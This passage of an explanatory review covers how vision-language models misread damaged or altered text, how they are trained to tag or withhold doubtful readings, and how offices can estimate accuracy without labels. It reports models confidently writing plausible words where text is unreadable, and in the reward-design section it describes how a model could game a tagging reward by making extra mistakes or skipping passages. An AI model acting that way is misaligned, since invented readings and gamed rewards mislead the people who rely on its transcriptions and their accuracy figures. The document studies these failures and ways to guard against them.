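| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95 | 31.33 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 2.93 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40 | 46.37 | 4.8 | 1.34 | 7.89 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96 | 53.69 | 1.1 | 0.36 | 1.66 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81 | 58.63 | 2.8 | 0.42 | 3.76 |

Qwen3.5-4B rewrote the word in 27.4% of its errors on altered words. Lee and colleagues describe this figure as a share of all altered words, but their four error categories add up to 100% without counting correct readings. Qwen3.5-4B restored about one scrambled word in 120, and olmOCR-2-7B about one in 35. Gardella and colleagues found that models also corrected misspellings inconsistently in the Berrutti archive.

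Gemini-3-Flash never restored a scrambled word, so a general VLM can avoid rewriting text this way. The specialist olmOCR-2-7B restored scrambled words more often than most of the general models, so training on documents does not prevent it.

### Errors on untouched words

The alterations caused more errors elsewhere on the page than on the altered words. An average English page has 599 words, of which scrambling changed about 44. On such a page, Qwen3.5-4B got one or two scrambled words wrong and about 12 untouched ones, compared with about two words in total on a clean page. The error rate on untouched words rose to about six times the clean rate for Qwen3.5-4B, seven times for Qwen3-VL-4B and nine times for olmOCR-2-7B. For Gemini-3-Flash it rose by only a fifth.

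Lee and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism produces these errors and the restored words. Skipped passages could also cause the errors, since skipping would remove altered and untouched words alike, and the two error rates are fairly close for most VLMs. The paper does not separate missing words from wrong ones in these rates.

### Pages left out of the comparison

Lee and colleagues compared each model's WER only on pages it processed successfully in every version. They excluded refusals, near-empty outputs, repetition loops and text in the wrong script. These exclusions barely affect most of the English results, because 12 of the 15 systems kept at least 498 of the 500 pages.

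Gemini-3-Flash kept only 456 of the 500 pages, although the paper lists no English failures for it. Gemini-2.5-Flash has a similar unexplained gap. On the pages that remain, scrambling raised Gemini-3-Flash's WER by 0.13 percentage points. If WER on the 44 missing pages had risen by 6.90 points, the average for InternVL3.5-4B, Gemini-3-Flash's overall rise would be about 0.7 points. That would still be the smallest rise of any general VLM, so the missing pages probably do not explain its good result. But an office would want to know why nearly one page in 11 is missing.

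The exclusions matter more in Chinese, where they left only 255 of Gemma4-E2B's 500 pages. Across all languages, the model failed about as often on original pages as on those with random or look-alike characters. Excluding its failures therefore hides how unreliable it is more than it hides the effect of the alterations.

The claim that older OCR is the most robust in all three languages is also too strong. In Chinese, alterations raised Tesseract's error rate more than Qwen3-VL-4B's. In Korean, random substitution hurt Tesseract more than it hurt any other system, and Tesseract already got 40% of words wrong on the original pages.

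### Exact instructions and product codes

The standard prompt didn't mention misspellings. In a separate run, Lee and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-VL-4B's prompt that pages might contain typos, with an instruction not to correct them. WER fell from 2.33% to 1.73% on scrambled pages but rose from 0.29% to 0.66% on clean ones. At those rates, the warning would reduce total errors only if nearly four in ten pages contained this much scrambled text.

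They also tested real product codes, whose characters, like those of the smudged account number, cannot be predicted from the language prior. On 150 business documents, some systems transcribed the pages with OCR and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which picked out the codes. Their median F1 score was 93.5%, against 68.6% for small VLMs that extracted the codes directly from the images. Claude may be better than the small models at finding the right codes, so the gap does not measure reading alone. Directly from the images, Qwen3.5-4B reached 93.8%, while Qwen3-VL-4B reached only 35.3%.

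### Inside one model

To find out where rewriting occurs, Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input through 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read that word in its original form and three altered forms. The model gave the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9% of scrambled cases, 6.0% of look-alike cases and none of the random cases.

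Lee and colleagues compared the model's internal numbers for the original and altered pages at every fourth layer and at the last. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.999 for the first third of the layers. By the last layer, it had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random strings. The model also gave the scrambled word more attention than it gave the original in most layers, so the researchers argue that it detects the change but fails to act on it.

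Lee and colleagues divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by similarity at the last layer. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the group with the highest similarity, where the model restored about 19% of words. They conclude that this similarity controls whether rewriting happens. But the last layer directly determines the first token of the answer, so two pages that lead to the same answer should have similar values there. The high similarity could therefore result from the model's selection of the original word rather than cause it. Changing the model's internal values and observing the output would be a better test of cause.

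Word length mattered too. The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer words. It restored only 20 words in total, so the exact cut-off is uncertain. Long words are probably harder because shuffling their middle letters leaves too little of the word to recognise.

In about another 4% of cases, the model returned an unrelated word, often a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. For example, it answered "keto" instead of "health" on a page about keto diet audiobooks, under every alteration. It also returned unrelated words for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so the alterations probably caused only a minority of the 4%.

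### Misspelt signs in familiar scenes

Gemini-3-Flash rewrote text when a picture suggested the usual spelling. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 781 scenes made with an image generator. The scenes contained misspelt words, such as "ieopard" in a scene that suggested a leopard, and the models were asked to read the words inside a red box.

Gemini 3 Flash returned the usual spelling for 11.0% of clear images and 20.0% of moderately blurred ones. Across all 15 models, the average rose from 26.4% to 37.0%. This supports the idea that models rely more on what is likely as the image gets weaker, although nobody fully checked that the blurred words were still legible. Cheng and colleagues built scenes that conflict with the text, so these rates do not predict how often models rewrite ordinary signs. Some cases may also be misreadings, especially those that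 depend on telling a lowercase *l* from an *i*.

Cheng and colleagues replaced everything outside the red box with grey to separate the scene's influence from the word's. GPT-5.2's rewriting rate on clear text fell from 29.6% to 11.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 9.0% to 2.4%. The letters had not changed, so the models were able to read many of the words that they rewrote when the scene was visible.

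Models rewrote 14% of words with four or five letters and 45% of those with at least ten, the opposite of the pattern in FaithC4. The difference is probably due to how the words were altered. FaithC4 shuffled most of a long word, while most of these misspellings changed only a character or two, so the rest of a long word still suggested one familiar spelling.

Reasoning before answering did not help the models copy more exactly. At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL rewrote 37.9% of words, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary version. In one case, its reasoning included the printed "uher" but flagged it as doubtful, and its answer was "usher". The gap was similar at 32 billion parameters but disappeared in the largest model.

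Different models also made the same corrections. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers on 474 images. Of those answers, 18 were wrong, 16 because all three models had written the usual spelling. Requiring the three models to agree removed most errors, but requiring a fourth to agree as well removed none of the remaining 18 and discarded 165 correct answers.

### Greek and Arabic editions

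On real scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the VLMs' misreadings were real words more often than those of two older programs, Tesseract and Kraken. In Arabic, 44.5% of the VLMs' misreadings appeared in a word list, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. The Greek figures were 27.2%, 21.2% and 17.1%. The VLMs also made some errors that neither older program made, including endless repetition, formatting code and Latin letters in Arabic lines. These errors were rare, but repetition in 49 Arabic lines raised one model's mean character error rate from 234% to 335%.

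The researchers then rendered new pages with altered text, as in FaithC4. Shuffling the words but keeping each one intact raised the median CER by at most 1.65 points for any VLM. Thoroughly shuffling the letters raised it by 11 to 42 points for the VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for the older programs.

Karamolegkou and colleagues say this could mean that VLMs correct text towards real words or that they read unfamiliar strings poorly. The second explanation seems more likely for the most heavily shuffled pages, which contain few recognisable words to restore. Qwen3-VL-4B also never restored a random string in FaithC4's single-word test.

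For three of the VLMs, they also measured how much each token depended on the image:

image gain = ln(probability with the image) − ln(probability without the image)

A gain of zero means the image did not change how likely the token was. In the Greek transcriptions, olmOCR-2-7B had a median gain of 0.17 for tokens in wrong whole words, so the image made a typical token in these words only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, or about seven times as likely. One model's wrong words can therefore come mostly from predicting likely text, while another's equally fluent errors come from misreading the image.

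However, a low gain does not prove that a model ignored the page. The calculation without the image still includes the text the model had already written, and that text came partly from the image. If the first half of a word leaves only one possible ending, the gain for the second half will be small even if the model read the word correctly.

Two methods meant to strengthen the image's influence gave different results in Greek and Arabic. M3ID favours tokens that become more likely when the model is given the image. It reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's median CER by 1.7 points in Greek but increased it by 2.9 points in Arabic. VCD favours tokens that are more likely with the clean image than with a noisy copy. It had no clear effect on that model in Greek and reduced its CER by 0.5 points in Arabic. A library would need to test such a method on its own books before using it.

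### A blurred image beside a clear text

Sometimes the likely answer is already in the prompt. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models two sources that supported different answers, and degraded one source at a time. In one test, they paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different number for the same question. They either blurred the charts and added noise to them, or deleted and replaced characters in the reports.

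Heavy damage to the chart made Qwen2.5-VL-7B switch to the report on 96% of the 188 questions where its choices were clear. Heavy damage to the report increased its use of the chart by only 4 percentage points, but the model already followed the chart almost every time, so the increase could not have been much larger. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities of the two answers, which can change even when the model's choice does not. By that measure too, all six open models shifted more when the chart was damaged than when the report was.

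The result changed when the two sources were different arithmetic problems, one shown as an image and the other supplied as text. Damaging the text then shifted five of the six models more than blurring the image did. Blurring had almost no effect on some of them, often because they already favoured the text. How much a model relies on a blurred image therefore depends on the task as well as the blur. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, but GPT-5.6-Luna showed the same contrast between charts and arithmetic.

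The experiment measures the influence of rival text in the prompt, not of expectations the model learned in training. Ghosh and colleagues also required a single answer, so a model could not report the conflict or say that the chart was unreadable. The same situation can arise when an office sends a model a photographed bill along with the amount the customer typed into a form. If the photograph is blurred, the model may return the typed amount, and software that compares its answer with the form will find a match.

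## Training models to mark text they cannot read

A wrong digit does less harm if the model marks it as doubtful, but asking a model to do this often fails. When researchers told VLMs to mark unreadable text in the Uruguayan archive, most of the models still wrote plausible words where the page was ruined. Other researchers have therefore trained models to abstain, which means declining to answer or marking part of an answer as unreadable. Another approach is to leave the VLM unchanged and train a much smaller program to predict its errors.

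### Why guessing pays

Developers mostly train VLMs to be accurate, and Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* that this encourages the models to guess. Suppose a smudge covers a digit, and the most likely reading has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct digit scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and a gap scores zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than leaving a gap whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

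This changes if a wrong digit costs points. If p is the chance that the guess is right and c is the penalty for a wrong one, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is better than leaving a gap only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong guess carries a penalty of one point, the model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of nine points, it should be more than 90% sure. A low penalty could work for building a search index, but reading a drug dose needs a high one.

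### Cards and receipts with damaged characters

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents KIE-HVQA, a test built at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Models must extract particular details from damaged identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. There are 2,000 training examples and 400 test items. Some images come from existing datasets. For others, the team generated 200 blank card and document templates and filled them with fictional details.

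Software located each character of an answer, then blurred or covered some of them. To label the damaged characters, He and colleagues cut out each one and showed it to two VLMs, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which each judged whether it was visible. A person settled disagreements. This check would miss a character that both models misjudged.

The labels distinguish clear characters, partly hidden ones that a person can still recognise, and unrecognisable ones. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden *e* and a completely hidden *t* and *i*. The model should mark the *e* as damaged but keep it, and leave blanks for the *t* and *i*. If it writes the whole word, it gets two of nine characters wrong and scores about 78%. An ordinary OCR test would give the whole word full marks and the version with gaps 78%.

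KIE-HVQA scores the clear characters, the damaged characters and the final text separately, because a model can read sharp digits well and still invent hidden ones. Each score is one minus the normalised edit distance. The training reward is a weighted sum of the three:

reward = c₁ × damaged score + c₂ × clear score + c₃ × final score

### How GRPO uses a reward

Both teams trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers for each image, and software calculates a reward for each one. It then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

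advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from its starting version. The method requires a formula that can score any answer, but nobody has to write an ideal answer for each image.

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some of the answers in a group, so it cannot teach a model to mark hidden characters if the model never does so. Both teams therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples that contain the marks.

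### Before and after training

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM with 7 billion parameters. The table shows its scores on KIE-HVQA, with two commercial models for comparison.

| System | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
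| After fine-tuning | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| After fine-tuning and GRPO | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The scores in the "before" row may be wrong. The paper labels the row as an 8-billion-parameter model but prints identical figures for the 72-billion version, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The 32-billion version averaged 22.14, which suggests that the true starting score was also low.

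The 28-point lead over GPT-4o is a difference in average edit scores, not in the share of answers without invented text, although He et al. describe it as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model not trained for this task, is 23 points.

The untrained models' scores on clear characters are suspiciously low. GPT-4o and Gemini read ordinary documents well, so they are unlikely to have misread most of the undamaged characters. They probably lost many points by failing to sort characters into the groups the test expects. Fine-tuning teaches that format and accounts for about 31 of the 37 points gained, so much of the improvement may have little to do with judging damage. The training data also included WildReceipt, the source of the test's receipts, and the reported averages add up only if receipts count for about 60% of each average.

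A comparison of different rewards is better evidence, because all the models in it had learned the format. When GRPO rewarded only clear characters, the score on damaged ones fell from 57.25 after fine-tuning alone to 44.15. With all three rewards, it rose to 61.34. Rewarding only clear text can therefore make a model worse at handling damaged text, which supports Guan and colleagues' argument.

The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On three groups of standard questions, the model's scores changed from 181 to 180, 181 to 179, and 182 to 183. However, He and colleagues don't report how often the model marked a readable character as hidden, and an office would need that figure to estimate its review costs.

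### Tags around doubtful words

Guan and colleagues' model transcribes everything, including its guesses, and puts tags around the parts it is likely to have got wrong. The tags follow a different rule from the labels in KIE-HVQA. If the model can correctly work out a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, it should leave the word untagged, even if the letters are invisible.

The better rule depends on the reader. Someone checking a food label probably doesn't mind if the model inferred the word "Calories", but a historian needs to know whether a name was on the page. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests both situations with scientific figures. It blurs some labels that a reader can work out from the rest of the figure, such as a legend entry identifiable by its colour, and others that a reader cannot. For the second kind, a truthful model should say that it cannot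 determine the answer.

An online summary, Paper Notes' *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, describes the training. An untrained model first transcribed damaged images, and software compared its output with the true text and put tags around its mistakes. A model learned to imitate these tagged transcriptions, then went through GRPO on 107,520 images. The reward was:

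reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × e × F

Here *e* is the normalised edit distance. *F* combines the tags' precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) with their recall (the share of wrong words that are tagged), giving more weight to precision.

Suppose a model writes three transcriptions of a 100-word page that differ only in their tags. Each has the same ten wrong words, so *e* is 0.10.

| Words tagged | Precision | Recall | Reward | Advantage in this group |
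|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0.900 | −0.89 |
| All 100 | 10% | 100% | 0.911 | −0.50 |
| 8, of which 6 are wrong | 75% | 60% | 0.964 | +1.40 |

A transcription that tags nothing gets no bonus, and one that tags everything gets very little because most of its tags are false alarms. The rewards are close together, but GRPO divides by their spread, so it still strongly favours the third transcription.

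The model could also game the reward by making extra mistakes and tagging them. The factor of 0.9 prevents this because tagging a mistake never fully restores the reward lost by making it. Ten wrong words with perfect tags score 0.99, and 20 score 0.98. When the researchers raised the factor to 1, which removed the penalty for perfectly tagged mistakes, the tags' F1 score rose to 0.811 but transcription accuracy fell to 76.7%. Another safeguard halves the bonus if the output is much longer or shorter than the true text, which discourages the model from skipping a passage and using one nearby tag to cover the gap.

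The final model's tags had an F1 score of 0.685 and a recall of 0.620, which implies a precision of about 0.77. Its word accuracy was 83.9%, almost the same as the 84.0% that Paper Notes lists for the same model without this training.

In 1,000 words, if each edit counts as one wrong word, the model would make about 161 errors and tag 130 words. Of the tagged words, 100 would be wrong and 30 would be correct. The tags would therefore catch more than half of the errors, but 61 would remain among the 870 untagged words. That is an error rate of 7.0% in the untagged text, compared with 16.1% before tagging.

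Commercial models did much worse at tagging. Claude Opus 4 had an F1 score of 0.205, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.163 and GPT-4o 0.039. These are all old models, and the trained model had the advantage of training on the same kind of image. Disagreement among five models predicted errors better, with an F1 score of 0.491.

### Predicting errors from inside the model

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues introduced latent representation probing in *Reading Between the Lines* (November 2025). They left the VLM unchanged and trained small classifiers, called probes, on its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each layer, they averaged these numbers over the words of an answer and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes for the five best layers then voted on whether to keep or withhold the answer.

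They compared this with other methods on four sets of questions about text in images and videos. Abstention accuracy is the share of questions on which a system either keeps a right answer or withholds a wrong one. Effective reliability scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1 and a withheld answer as 0, so a system that withholds everything scores 0. The table shows averages over the four sets.

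| Method | Abstention accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Abstention accuracy, Gemma3-12B | Effective reliability, Qwen | Effective reliability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Tell it to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.427 | 0.504 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
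| Agreement among five answers | 0.646 | 0.714 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Train a VLM to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Probes on hidden states | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The probes did best on both models, although on Gemma they were only slightly better at abstaining than checking whether five answers agreed. Asking Gemma for its confidence was worse than withholding every answer. Qwen almost never used the option to say "I don't know", possibly because it prioritized the request for an answer. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* finds that even newer and larger VLMs tend to follow instructions too strictly, which often leads them to invent things.

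The most useful layers were usually in the middle of the network, so some information about likely errors seems to fade before the model writes its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) found a similar gap between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities. The test used 100 food photographs with simulated damage, not text. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% in every condition. Under the strongest simulated glare, token probability was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence.

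Neither stated confidence nor average token probability reflected how much accuracy dropped in severe darkness. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while stated confidence fell by about three percentage points and average token probability by about six. *Know What You do Not Know* likewise found that three VLMs became worse at estimating their own uncertainty as image damage increased.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. Probes trained on Qwen's answers about charts, maps and web pages made the right decision 76% of the time on that material but only 54% of the time on the other three test sets, where withholding every answer would have done slightly better. Probes trained on the most varied set reached 67% on the others, so more varied training data seems to help.

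Yao and colleagues also tested probes on altered images and questions, such as images with white boxes over the text, and the probes averaged 0.825 in abstention accuracy. They take this as evidence that the probes detect uncertainty in general. But covering the text probably makes most answers wrong, so a probe that nearly always withheld the answer would also have scored well. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so customers of a closed commercial service can't add it themselves.

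### Fewer errors in fewer fields

Every method that withholds or flags answers trades coverage, the share of results that the system accepts without review, for a lower error rate. Suppose a system reads 1,000 fields and gets 80 wrong. If it flags 100 fields that contain 60 of the errors, 20 errors remain among the other 900, an error rate of 2.2%. Flagging 100 fields at random would catch about eight errors and leave the error rate at 8%.

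The system can flag more fields by requiring higher confidence, but finding each additional error usually takes more checks. This table extends the invented example.

| Fields flagged | Errors among them | Coverage | Error rate in accepted fields | Extra checks per extra error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 8.0% | – |
| 100 | 60 | 90% | 2.2% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 74 | 70% | 0.9% | 14 |
| 500 | 78 | 50% | 0.4% | 50 |

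If a check costs $0.20 and a missed error costs $5, finding one more error is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 25 checks. The office should then flag 300 fields rather than 500. A hospital would assign a much higher cost to a wrong dose and might check every dose.

These rates hold only while the incoming images stay similar. Suppose the photographs get worse and errors double to 160, but the system still flags 100 fields, which now contain 70 errors. The other 900 fields contain 90 errors, so 10% of the accepted results are wrong. This can happen when confidence hardly falls as errors multiply, as was the case with Ferdous's darkest photographs. Accuracy estimates based on confidence scores have the same weakness.

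### Real scans and human reviewers

Guan and colleagues' test images, like those in KIE-HVQA, have damage added by software. In KIE-HVQA the damage targets the characters of the answer, so a model may learn to recognise the border of an artificial patch, which real fading lacks, instead of judging how much of a letter remains. Systems that lose little accuracy on simulated damage can lose much more when someone prints and photographs the same pages, and they may also become less reliable at marking text they cannot read.

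A better test would use real images with known text, such as the 8,398 that Tang and Shin took from their 1,699 videos. This could show whether a model's tags cover the words it gets wrong, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Reviewing the marks also takes time. At the rate calculated above for Guan and colleagues' model, a 300-word page would have about 39 tagged words. At ten seconds a word, checking them would take six and a half minutes a page, or more than 1,000 hours for 10,000 pages. Pages with milder damage should need fewer tags. An office could use other models for a first check, and *Consensus Entropy* (2025) proposes relying on agreement among several VLMs. But models can make the same error. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all corrected the same misspelt signs.

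Sometimes the reviewer can't read the text either. In the example with 100 flagged fields, suppose the reviewer corrects 45 of the 60 errors but can't read the other 15 fields. If the reviewer leaves those blank, the 985 completed fields contain 20 errors, or 2.0%. If the reviewer guesses and gets all 15 wrong, the full 1,000 fields contain 35 errors, or 3.5%. The guesses are also harder to question later, because the record shows that a person checked them.

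Showing the model's guess could make this worse, since it may influence how the reviewer reads a smudge. Guan and colleagues' tags leave the guess in place, while KIE-HVQA requires a gap. One precaution is to hide the model's reading until reviewers have typed their own, and to let them enter "unreadable". An insurer can then ask the customer for a new photograph, much as Be My AI's warnings let a blind user try again. An archive may have no better copy, so its database needs a place to record the gap. If the software removes the tags when it imports the text, the guess becomes a silent failure again.

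## Estimating accuracy on production images without labels

An office that buys a document reader usually knows how the reader scored on a labelled test set. It doesn't know how accurate the reader is on production images, the pictures that customers and staff send, because nobody has typed out the correct text for them. To estimate this accuracy, the office can label a small sample of production images. Otherwise it has to assume how they differ from the test images, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on that assumption.

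### Checking a random sample by hand

The most dependable method is to pick fields at random, have people type what they see, and compare the result with the system's output. If a share *p* of *n* fields is correct, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 90% of 400 sampled fields are correct, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. Halving the margin takes 1,600 fields. The size of the whole collection hardly affects the margin. For the Biodiversity Heritage Library's *An evaluation of taxonomic name finding* (2008), volunteers marked the scientific names on 392 random pages, about 0.01% of the library's scanned books at the time, and compared them with the OCR text.

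The formula assumes that the fields are independent, but fields from one photograph share its blur. Suppose the 400 fields come from 20 forms with 20 fields each, and errors on the same form have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then equivalent to only about 138 independent fields, and the margin grows to 5 points. Taking one field from each of 400 forms avoids this.

A stratified sample, which draws separately from each quality level, can estimate accuracy more precisely with the same number of checks. In the earlier mix, 70% of images are clean, 20% mildly damaged and 10% badly damaged, and the system reads them with 98%, 90% and 60% accuracy. A plain random sample of 400 would include about 40 badly damaged images, giving a margin of error of about 15 points either way for accuracy on them. If the office instead checks 190 clean, 115 mildly damaged and 95 badly damaged images, that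 margin shrinks to 10 points and the overall margin from 2.6 to 2.0. It must then weight each level's accuracy by that level's true share of the stream, because simply counting correct answers in this sample would give about 87% instead of 92.6%.

Small samples are weak evidence about rare errors. If 400 checks find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 wrong fields in a million.

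### Reweighting the test results

An office can estimate accuracy on production images without transcribing them. It sorts the images by quality, then averages the accuracies measured at each quality level in the labelled test, weighting each by the share of production images at that level.

If software does the sorting, its mistakes distort the shares. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use a standard correction:

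true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a blur detector flags 17% of images. If it catches 80% of blurred images and wrongly flags 10% of sharp ones, the true share of blurred images is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The office has to measure the detector's two rates on images that a person has graded, and the rates may change when the camera changes.

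Reweighting also magnifies the noise in small groups. OmniDocBench originally had 28 fuzzy scans among 981 pages. For an archive where 20% of pages are fuzzy, each of those 28 would have to count about seven times as much as in the original average. One more error among them would then move the estimate by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.1.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for valid reweighting: every kind of production input must also occur in the test set, and the correct answer for a given input must not change. Sorting images by quality level also requires the system to be as accurate on production images rated "badly damaged" as on test images with the same rating.

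Glare can break these conditions. If no test image has glare, there is no result to weight, however large the test set is. Putting glared pages in the "badly damaged" group hides this gap by assigning them the accuracy measured on other kinds of damage. Suppose accuracy is 60% on the creased pages in the test but only 20% on pages with glare. If glared pages make up 5% of production images, the estimate is two points too high, and the test results would not show the error.

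One remedy is to add the missing damage to labelled images. Mohammad and Younis did something similar with two misleading cues, scene context and overlaid text, in questions about whether an object is present. They edited 100 labelled images to measure how much each cue increased a VLM's error rate, then multiplied that increase by the cue's estimated share in the new images. In tests planned in advance on two new image collections, choosing a model by this score gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by error on the original images. The score did not help on a third collection. The study supports this calculation for those two cues but doesn't show how well it works for blur or glare.

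### Detecting that the images have changed

An office can also test whether recent images differ from the test images at all. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, years before current VLMs. Each method reduced an image to a few numbers and ran a two-sample test to check whether two batches could plausibly come from the same source.

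The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether a single feature, such as sharpness, is distributed differently in test and production images. Suppose 30% of test images have a sharpness score below 50, but 45% of production images do. If that 15-point gap is the largest at any score, it is the test statistic. With 500 images in each batch, chance alone would produce a gap above about 9 points only one time in 20, so the result indicates a shift. With 100 images in each batch, the cut-off is about 19 points, and the test would not detect the same difference. Testing many features requires a stricter cut-off, since one of them may exceed the usual one by chance.

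The best features overall for detecting shifts were the probabilities the existing classifier gave to each possible answer. With 1,000 new images, tests using these probabilities detected 84% of the simulated shifts when every image was affected, but only 54% when one in ten was. This is a serious weakness for documents, because a tenth of the images can cause most of the errors.

A detected shift does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from angles in one half of a full rotation and tested it on the other half. The shift was easy to detect but did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in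 Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the image-text model CLIP maintained or even improved its accuracy on some shifted images, while an existing method for estimating its uncertainty became much less reliable.

An insurer that switches to blue paper might therefore get an alarm even though accuracy hasn't dropped. A small reflection over one digit might change the answer but barely alter the average brightness of the page.

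Rabanser and colleagues suggest using an alarm to decide which images to label. They train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then label the images it most confidently classifies as new. If the original system does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. But these are the most unusual images, so the office still needs to label a random sample to estimate accuracy on the whole stream.

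### Counting low-confidence answers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. For example, suppose two archives contain identical smudged digits that could be 3s or 8s, and a system reads them all as 8. If the digits were originally 8s in one archive and 3s in the other, its accuracy is 100% in the first and 0% in the second. The images, outputs and confidence scores are the same in both, so a method would need outside knowledge of the true digits to tell the archives apart.

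Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), assumes that the relation between confidence and errors stays roughly the same. It finds a confidence threshold on labelled test data such that the share of items below it equals the error rate. It then counts how many production items fall below that threshold:

estimated accuracy = 1 − share of production items below the threshold

Suppose a system is 90% accurate on a test, and 10% of the test items fall below the confidence threshold. If 18% of production items fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On image and text classifiers from 2022, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

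The method works if the number of correct answers below the threshold matches the number of wrong answers above it. This invented example shows how blurred pages can upset that balance.

| Per 1,000 fields | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 100 | 180 |
| Correct but below the threshold | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong but above the threshold | 30 | 120 |
| All wrong fields | 100 | 260 |
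| Accuracy estimated by ATC | 90% | 82% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 74% |

On the blurred pages, the system fills gaps with likely words and gives them high confidence, even when they are wrong. These confident errors rise from 30 to 120, while correct answers with low confidence rise only from 30 to 40. The estimate is therefore too high by 80 fields (120 minus 40), or eight percentage points.

For a VLM, the office also has to combine many token probabilities into one score. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the geometric mean. Suppose a model writes an eight-digit account number, with a probability of 0.99 for seven digits and 0.50 for the other. The geometric mean is 0.91, which looks fairly safe even though one digit is as likely to be wrong as right. The lowest probability, 0.50, would be a better warning when every digit must be correct. Some models' confidence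 varies too little for a threshold to be much use. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was nearly constant at about 0.999 on one set of questions about images.

Confident errors are common in handwriting recognition too. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a model for Old Nepali manuscripts made 941 token errors, only 236 of which were low-confidence predictions. ATC could still estimate the number of errors correctly if about as many correct tokens had low confidence as wrong tokens had high confidence, but the two counts would have to stay about equal on worse scans.

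Average token probability can miss a large loss of accuracy. On Ferdous's severely darkened food photographs, it barely fell while accuracy collapsed. ATC might have done better, because even a small fall in probability can push many items below a threshold. But at that darkness the probabilities hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so there is little reason to trust a count based on them.

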